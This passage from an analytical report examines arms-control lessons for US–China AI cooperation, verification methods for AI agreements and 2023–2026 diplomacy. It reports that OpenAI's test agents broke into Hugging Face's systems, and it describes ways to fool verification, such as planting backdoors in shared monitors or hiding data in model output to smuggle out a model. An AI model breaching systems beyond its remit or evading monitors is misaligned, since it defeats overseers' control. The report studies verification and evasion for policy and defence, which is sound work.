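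At Stockholm, political change came before inspections. The talks began in January 1984 but made little progress on inspections until Gorbachev decided to accept them. The inspections may then have strengthened trust by letting Western officers see Soviet exercises for themselves, but so much else was changing by 1987 that we can't isolate their effect.

In 2014 China and the United States adopted rules for encounters at sea, much like those the Americans and Soviets had agreed in 1972, and the following year they added rules for aircraft. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy operated around the world and wanted its ships to be safe near American ones. China, by contrast, objects largely to the American presence near its coast, and may benefit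 when an intercept frightens an American crew. This suggests that such rules work when both sides want to avoid the same accident, and that trust matters less.

### Do rivals use arms control for advantage?

Some sceptics think arms control is misguided from the start. Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so they have no common idea of stability to build on. He agrees with Reagan that countries arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and France, for example, could easily reach agreements with the United States but don't need them.

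Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. American officials hoped it would reduce the Soviet Union's incentive to build more offensive missiles. Instead, he writes, the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy military targets came after the treaty. In his view, Moscow wanted to hold back American technology in areas where the Soviet Union was behind. He adds that the Soviet Union repeatedly cheated on agreements and that Russia later violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

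Russia's violation of the INF Treaty is good evidence that a state can exploit a rival's restraint long after an earlier, friendlier government signed the agreement. The ABM Treaty example is less convincing. The United States was adding multiple warheads to its own missiles in the same years, and both sides might have built even more warheads if each had also faced a growing missile defence. Trachtenberg's argument also doesn't count much against hotlines. He favours regular communication with Russia and China, though he expects it to reveal more disagreements than it resolves.

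More broadly, two states can benefit from the same agreement even when their purposes differ. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage. Successful agreements have often served several at once, and the article argues that the ABM Treaty served all three. It also acknowledges that states often use negotiations to compete, as sceptics claim. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States used naval limits to hold Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of their own, and Japan and Germany later sought an advantage by cheating.

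By this reasoning, a selfish motive behind a proposal is not enough reason for a government to reject it. The government also has to ask whether it would gain too, and whether it could detect cheating in time. In the Helsinki Final Act, for example, the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, which Soviet dissidents later used against their own government. Despite these different aims, the two sides agreed to give three weeks' notice of large military exercises.

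## Technical assessments: what joint safety work and inspection would reveal

Joint work on some subjects in AI safety could reveal far more to a rival than advance notice of a military exercise does. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to separate the safer subjects from the riskier ones. They note that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, while their governments have done much less together.

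### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a state runs when it cooperates with a rival on safety research:

- The research may advance what AI can do everywhere, which a state will dislike if it hoped to make those gains alone.
- The rival may gain more than the state does, from the results or from the knowledge and equipment that the two sides share.
- The work may expose secrets outside AI. To estimate how AI could help someone attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses.
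- The rival may use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

This list covers the fears that a safety offer will expose secrets or make a rival more capable. It leaves out the fear of a frozen lead, because joint research does not limit what either side may build. Sabotage, which is also on the list, raises the fear of a one-sided promise. If one team hid a flaw in a jointly designed monitoring system, its government could later pretend to comply with an agreement.

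### How safety research makes AI more capable

After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, so it may respond to a question with similar questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that rate higher. Raters can teach the model to refuse requests for instructions for making a nerve agent by marking such instructions down, and can also make it more useful by rewarding clear and accurate answers. That gain in usefulness is a *capability externality*, an improvement in AI's abilities that is a side effect of safety research.

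*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, adds that RLHF can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality. It also says that a safety test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train it to do so, and that safety research into how models work internally has inspired a few designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Chinese developers would find these designs especially valuable, because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips.

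How much a rival gains depends on what it already knows. Chinese researchers published their own version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2023, so an American who explained the basic idea would reveal nothing new. A leading laboratory's detailed methods for collecting and using human ratings might still help a rival a great deal.

### Which subjects are safer

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work for their four risks. The first is verification research, which develops ways to check claims about AI systems. The second is protocols, which are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The third is infrastructure, meaning shared software or computers for safety research, and the fourth is evaluations, which test what models can do.

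| | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the two sides check only known claims | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | No | Very little | Avoidable | No direct access, but a state may shape standards to suit itself |
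| **Infrastructure** | Possible, though probably a small addition | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable |
| **Evaluations** | Only indirectly | Yes, if testers share ways to get more out of a model | Depends on the subject | Depends on access to the models |

The paper rates verification research and protocols as the easier areas for cooperation, but it doesn't rule out the other two. These ratings are expert judgements, because nobody has measured how much information leaks from each kind of project. The paper leaves the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols are safe largely because they record what everybody already knows, which also limits what a state would gain from them.

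Suppose American and Chinese engineers develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used. They first agree on the claim to check, such as that a run stayed below a certain limit. Then they design the method and test it on a small model that anyone can download. Finally, each team tries to cheat without being detected. Neither side has to show the other its own models, and knowing how to measure a training run doesn't help anyone train a better model.

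Some risk remains, because methods built into hardware may require detailed knowledge of existing chips, and either team could plant a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Suppose the same engineers want to test how far each country's best model could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists first have to write the questions, which may itself require dangerous knowledge. The testers then look for ways to get the best possible answers from the model, because a weak result might only mean that they asked badly. These techniques can also improve the model at other tasks. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their systems.

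The testers may also need privileged access to the models, which gives them a chance to tamper. Even the final score could be dangerous, because a state that wanted its model to have the knowledge being tested could use the test to measure its progress.

Rivals could reveal much less by testing for something less sensitive, such as false or biased answers. They could also share the software that runs tests while keeping their own test questions secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has published such software, called Inspect.

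### RAND's narrower proposal

RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss how to manage AI instead. The two governments could compare their frameworks for managing risk, the "red lines" at which a system's abilities call for greater concern, and their lessons from running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

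This advice is stricter than that of Bucknall and colleagues, who consider some technical work on verification suitable. RAND mainly worries that technical help with safety would also make Chinese AI more capable. It also warns that people may take more risks with safer AI, as American officials feared Pakistan would with better warhead locks. A Chinese commander might put a more controllable system into a weapon that is still too unreliable, and so cause the crisis the safety work was meant to prevent. RAND admits that discussions of management could have the same effect, though they would reveal fewer technical details.

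RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to start meeting now, so that they already know each other if their governments later need to cooperate on something harder. It cites the history of warhead locks as evidence that earlier contact matters. Ding's cases support this for complex devices, but not for the simple locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union.

A sceptic could object that any regular contact transfers know-how, whatever is on the agenda. Bucknall and colleagues give some evidence for this. American companies' joint ventures in China significantly boosted its technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The objection also fits Hecker's view that Chinese weapons scientists mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories worked.

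The Microsoft laboratory also shows that both sides can benefit. In 2015 a team there helped developers around the world by introducing *deep residual networks*, a way of building much deeper neural networks. The objection is strongest against projects in which people work side by side for years. People have far fewer chances to learn a craft at a two-day meeting about incident reports, particularly when the two countries' researchers already write papers together.

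RAND also considers the opposite argument, that China's researchers will discover most American techniques anyway. It accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. A government that believes such a short lead could matter will be reluctant to share anything technical, even if its rival might soon discover it.

### What inspectors would need to establish

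If rival states agree to limit AI, each must check what the other is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares happened as described and followed the rules, and that the state is not hiding any other computing, either inside a known data centre or at a secret one. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so a small laboratory would escape these checks.

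Several methods could do part of this work.

| Method | What inspectors see | What stays hidden | Readiness | Main ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declarations and site visits** | Buildings, power use, chips | Models, data and code | Usable now | Keep a site secret or disguise its work |
| **Records from chips** | Signed summaries of what the chips did | The model and its training data | Years of development | Tamper with the chips or use others |
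| **Network taps** | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | The data itself | Design only | Hide messages in AI output or use another exit |
| **Confidential tests** | The result of an agreed test | The model and the questions | Small trial between partners | Supply a different model or break the hardware |
| **Informants and intelligence** | Whatever people reveal or agencies collect | Hard to predict | Usable now | Lie, or employ only loyal staff |

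The studies behind this table are mostly designs and expert assessments, and none reports a trial between rival governments. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

### Declarations and visits

Each government could declare its large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Other states could use satellites to look for undeclared data centres, including by the heat they give off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and considers physical inspection ready to use.

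Inspectors who visit a data centre can confirm that it exists but learn little about what its chips are calculating. Large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, but so do climate simulations. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and no systematic study has shown how well the software would work if they were. Nor has any published study measured how often power readings would produce false alarms.

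In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that wider access for inspectors can often make up for immature verification technology. This would help a government that wants an agreement quickly, but it worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors who enter a data centre to examine its chips can also learn how its owners protect it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) recommend that states build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less.

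Inspectors also need access to sites that a government has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever used this right. A similarly strong rule for AI might do little if governments feared that demanding an inspection would cause a quarrel.

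### Records made by the chips

Some AI chips contain a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The chip can use this key to sign a record of the software it has loaded, so an inspector can tell if anyone later altered the record. More ambitious designs add a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, which would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such processors could issue "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how.

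Inspectors could learn from these receipts how much computing and data a training run used and how large the model was, without seeing the model itself. But an owner might be able to pass off computing work done elsewhere as training data. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), acknowledges that the receipts reveal nothing about data centres whose chips lack the feature.

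Current chips aren't secure enough for this. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari thinks a determined owner could easily manipulate them. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia did not claim that its protected computing mode could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that better chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

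The inspected state would have its own reason for suspicion. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. If the United States designed the chips, China could not be sure that they contained only a meter. Some proposals would let an outside authority switch off chips whose licence had expired. Chinese officials would then have a fear much like that of the Pakistani officials who suspected a "kill switch" in American warhead locks.

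### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the cables instead. Devices on every line between a data centre and the outside world would calculate *hashes* of the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies a file like a fingerprint. Anyone with the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash alone.

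The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, so the inspectors don't need to check everything.

The owner also needs to know that the device isn't sending anything else. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side would then have to trust a processor that the other built, which avoids the main political problem with records from chips.

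The owner could still hide information in an AI model's ordinary answers. When inspectors rerun a model to check its output, tiny rounding differences can change some of the words, so they have to accept small discrepancies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use these to hide about a tenth of a bit in each *token*, a word or piece of a word. At that rate, the owner of a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out a stolen or forbidden model of one terabyte in less than three days. Engineers could prevent most of this by making the calculations exactly repeatable, which some developers already do.

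The design mainly prevents a state from getting the results of secret work out of a data centre but does not directly stop the work. It also assumes that inspectors have found every other way data could leave, including radio signals. Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could make a demonstration version within months.

### Tests that neither side can see into

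The hardest information to protect is the model itself and the questions inspectors want to ask it. *Confidential computing* is a partial solution. The two sides encrypt their secrets and send them to a protected area of a chip, which runs a program both have approved and releases only the result.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial run by OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They ran a biology test on an H100 chip. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Both sides first worked with invented data, so they could agree on the program without seeing each other's material.

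The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. People spent most of the time writing, reviewing and approving the program. The trial showed that two organizations could agree on a joint test, but they were partners with no reason to attack each other's systems. The external researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide.

In *AI Verification*, published in April 2026, Harack writes that developers could use this approach at scale today. That seems optimistic, since Trask and colleagues list larger clusters and the protection of a model's design among the problems they still have to solve. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

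For more sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build and guard together. A laboratory would hand over a hash of its model and later load the model into the centre, where the hash would reveal whether it had substituted a weaker one. The computers would run the inspectors' questions and release only the verdict. The questions would also have to stay secret, or the laboratory could train its model to pass them while keeping the forbidden abilities.

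But the hash shows only that the laboratory has not changed the model since handing it over. Inspectors would still need records from the chips or the network to know that this is the model in use. A neutral centre that held both countries' best models would also be a very attractive target for spies.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could in principle use one to prove that a training run had stayed within a limit, without taking the model anywhere. Ansari reports that such proofs are too inefficient for training runs of this size. Researchers have instead proposed saving copies of the model during training and rerunning selected parts of the run on trusted computers. These methods still need research, partly because a cheat might prepare false data that would pass a partial rerun.

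### Informants and intelligence agencies

Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up because they need no new technology. Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families, and financial rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers. None of this works well if a government picks loyal staff or frightens them into silence.

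Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other side's consent by tracking chip purchases, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. Arms control treaties since SALT I have protected some of this activity by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. But an agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to check compliance with an agreement could also copy the laboratory's models. The laboratory's government would have no way to tell which the agency intended.

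A ban on research would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters that small effectively impossible to find. Researchers often need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work. That chance may shrink if AI systems take over the research, because a government can copy software more quietly than it can hire people.

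### Combining the methods, and how long they would take

Baker and colleagues want states to use several methods at once, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Suppose that four methods each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given period. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 34 per cent. That is more than the roughly 27 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model. But the methods may fail together, because a government able to hide a data centre from satellites would probably also keep its staff away from inspectors.

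Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not reliably check compliance with rules on computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They conclude this even assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in weapons, because few armed forces would let a rival examine their weapons.

Ansari is less optimistic about the timing and finds that the hardware controls most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. The two assessments differ partly because Ansari focuses on chips, while Harack and colleagues expect more from separate devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems.

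Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This is a serious objection to rules about how a model must behave, but a weaker one to limits on chips or computing power, which inspectors can at least try to measure.

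The United States and China could learn more by repeating the OpenMined trial with a model and questions that are just as harmless. There is a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues say this helped arms control agreements make progress. An AI version could also invite each team to try to steal the other's stand-in secrets, which the partners in the OpenMined trial had no reason to attempt.

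## The record of US–China AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not come close to an agreement that would need chip records or network taps to verify. In 2023 and 2024 they agreed on a few general sentences about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Less than two weeks earlier, Chinese state media had attacked an American proposal to slow AI down as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

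### The first talks

In November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not commit to any limits. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed after the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry.

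That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Neither had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine, so the promise required little change from either and was weak evidence of their intentions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years after Geneva without official talks on AI.

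President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both countries worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. That threat is easier to discuss than a race to superintelligence, because measures against criminals need not limit either government. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the September talks would be the first on AI between the two countries under Trump.

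Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the whole relationship. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity" because each government could claim the agreement it wanted.

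### WAICO and Pax Silica

Both governments were also gathering partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries working together to secure chips, minerals and other supplies the AI industry needs. China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some in American policy circles saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, described Pax Silica as an attempt to exclude China.

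Both complaints have some basis, since Pax Silica leaves China out and an organization in Shanghai gives China more influence over rules that other countries may later adopt. But neither fact shows what the founders wanted. Even if the United States cared only about a reliable supply of chips, it would choose suppliers that China could not pressure. China would probably still host the organization itself if it sincerely wanted poorer countries to have a say in AI.

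Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, before China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Yet Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators pointed to those partnerships in particular when they argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race. The partnerships may have made Washington keener, but they can't have been its original reason for seeking talks.

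By late summer each country was also treating the other's technology as a threat. Xiao lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and network-connected power inverters. China's national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao warns that such steps could lead to a cycle of escalation that would undermine the new dialogue. Any one of them could still be a sensible precaution, because software and power equipment can give an outsider hidden access.

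### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due at the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies had to slow the growth of AI models' capabilities. One of his reasons was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do more of that work.

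Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a critical Chinese commentary, describes the domestic part of Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would assess the most advanced models, and the leading companies would coordinate their safety standards. The government would remove any antitrust obstacles to this coordination. Amodei also compared limiting the speed of AI development to the Cold War talks on limiting strategic weapons. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him within a day.

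The essay also proposed measures against China, which Global Times lists as a strict ban on selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, a crackdown on distillation, and tighter security at AI companies. *Distillation* means training one model on another model's answers, which can cheaply copy much of the other model's ability. Tighter security would make it harder to steal a model's *weights*, the numbers a developer needs to run the model.

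Global Times was attacking the essay, so its summary should be read with some caution. But a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, supports the main point. It reports that Amodei wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers to maintain the American lead, because he thought a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. According to Global Times, he also wanted to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. If so, the order resembled that of the Baruch Plan, in which the United States would give up its advantage last.

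### How China replied

On 14 September, an editorial in the state-owned *China Daily* called the proposal "self-serving". It argued that American restrictions were moving from hardware to software because curbs on chips had not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. It compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

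Two days later, Qi (2026) quoted several Chinese experts in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down. He thought American companies would keep developing AI while asking others to stop. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said that Americans always assume other countries will treat them the way they would treat other countries.

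Huxiu's commentary argued that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. The title refers to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. According to the commentary, China would have to accept American terms or take the blame for refusing to make AI safe. Acheson had put the Soviet Union in much the same position over NATO.

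Chinese officials were also warning about the danger Amodei had described. On 14 September, the day of the *China Daily* editorial, the Standardisation Administration of China released a new AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of AI developing beyond human expectations and control deserved "attention and vigilance". *China Daily* called for cooperation on problems whose consequences neither country could manage alone, and welcomed the coming talks.

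### What Americans feared

American politicians had their own reasons to distrust a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they built but that the country had to stay ahead. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

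This fear is reasonable, because neither government can reliably check that the other has stopped. It is also stronger when the gap between them is small. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent in overall performance. Qi uses the figure to explain American anxiety, but it also means that the United States could quickly lose its lead if it paused and China did not. The sentences quoted from the Chinese framework call for vigilance but contain no promise to slow down.

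After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese developers had used distillation to copy abilities from American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards. Xiao, who describes this dispute, does not say whether the copying took place. If it did, a slowdown without measures against copying would have let Chinese companies keep gaining from American work while American companies held back.

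Trump objected to sharing anything that would help China. On 26 September, after his summit with Xi, he said that the United States was far ahead and that whoever is in the lead does not want to share, according to VietNamNet, citing the Russian broadcaster RT. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that three days later he also rejected working with Xi to govern AI, saying this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

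The fears on the two sides fit the four suspicions unevenly.

| Suspicion | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| **It freezes the proposer's lead** | A slowdown would preserve American dominance | A slowdown would give China time to catch up |
| **It exposes secrets** | Little sign of this in the replies | Chinese developers could copy American models or steal their weights |
| **It makes the rival more capable** | Little sign of this in the replies | Cooperation would help China build better AI |
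| **It binds only the side that keeps its word** | American companies would keep going while others slowed | China would race on behind a pause |

The Chinese replies focused on the fear that cooperation would freeze the US lead in place. The fear of exposing secrets came up much less, perhaps because nobody had yet proposed sending inspectors to Chinese laboratories. *China Daily* and Huxiu also raised a fear not listed in the table, that the United States would write the rules and China would have to accept them.

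### A shared fear, or terms that favoured one side?

In September, the two countries may have feared the same thing but been too suspicious to act on it. The Chinese framework is good evidence for this. If recursive self-improvement is a real danger when Chinese officials warn about it, an American executive's warning can hardly be dismissed as a pretext.

But Beijing could also have rejected the proposal because it understood the terms. Amodei openly wanted to keep the United States ahead, so Chinese officials did not have to infer his motive. Some Americans distrusted the plan as well. Huxiu reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so they could form a cartel. He said they could slow down on their own if they really thought their unreleased models were dangerous. Reactive devaluation of a foreign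 rival's ideas can't explain his response, because he was criticizing fellow Americans.

The proposal's terms explain China's rejection better than mistrust alone does. China would have had good reason to refuse a ban on chips even if neutral scientists had written the same proposal.

Amodei may sincerely have wanted the lead for the sake of safety. Jervis pointed out that a state can take more risks with cooperation if it can survive being cheated. A larger lead would let the United States slow down and still have time to respond if China did not. To China, the same lead would look like lasting inferiority. The measures that might make a slowdown safe enough for the United States would therefore make it unacceptable to China, even if both governments wanted to avoid losing control of AI.

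Amodei's three measures pose this problem to different degrees, though Global Times treated them all as containment. Better protection for model weights is close to purely defensive, because it prevents theft but leaves Chinese companies free to develop their own models. A ban on advanced chips also affects Chinese factories and hospitals that want to use AI. Action against distillation falls somewhere in between, because it protects American research but may also restrict how Chinese customers use the answers they pay for.

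The Chinese critics were less convincing about motives. Qi's experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to hold China back. If every American position counts as containment, nothing an American says could show good faith. The critics also tended to treat the companies and the government as one actor, although Johnson and Trump opposed slowing down.

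According to Huxiu, Trump said that China would be the biggest winner from a slowdown, while *China Daily* said that a slowdown would protect the American lead. They were probably imagining different slowdowns. China would gain if only American companies held back, but the American lead would probably last longer if both countries held back while the United States tightened its chip controls. An offer of equal restraint without new chip controls would have been a better test of whether Beijing was willing to slow down at all, but neither government made one in September.

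### The September agreement

The official talks went ahead despite the quarrel. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry announced the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of these talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This made officials who mainly dealt with tariffs responsible for AI safety, but it also brought the subject into the most active channel between the two governments.

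VietNamNet reports that, at a meeting with He in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. There was concern at the time about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published its own version the next day.

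| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November |
| **Channel** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The substance is almost the same, but the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China kept using "AI" in its own text. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying that China respected the American wording and that countries could seek a consensus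 as the technology developed. Trump said his conversation with Xi about AI had been fairly short and mostly about the new name.

The White House seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the choice of name may have no practical effect. If the term meant only future systems far more capable than people, the agreement would not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

More importantly, neither government said what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that engineers contained the problem with help from an open Chinese model developed by Z.ai. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about any similar attack by an American system on an American company, or only about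 one that seemed likely to spread.

Chinese negotiators apparently wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people involved in the talks. It said the November round could define serious risks and severe loss of control, and could settle which incidents the two sides had to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to do so. It also favored giving more countries a voice in AI governance.

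In early September, Xiao had criticized Beijing for letting the United States shape the discussion by not publishing a clear agenda of its own. The October account partly filled that gap. It also called for stricter rules than either government had announced, which is surprising because China has often left American crisis calls unanswered. But it is easy to ask for a strict reporting rule, and China has not yet had to report an incident of its own.

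The agreement was possible partly because it avoided most of the four suspicions. It did not slow anyone's research or transfer any technology, and each government could decide which secrets to leave out of a warning. The main remaining suspicion was that one side would report its accidents while the other hid them. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi told him that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

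### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

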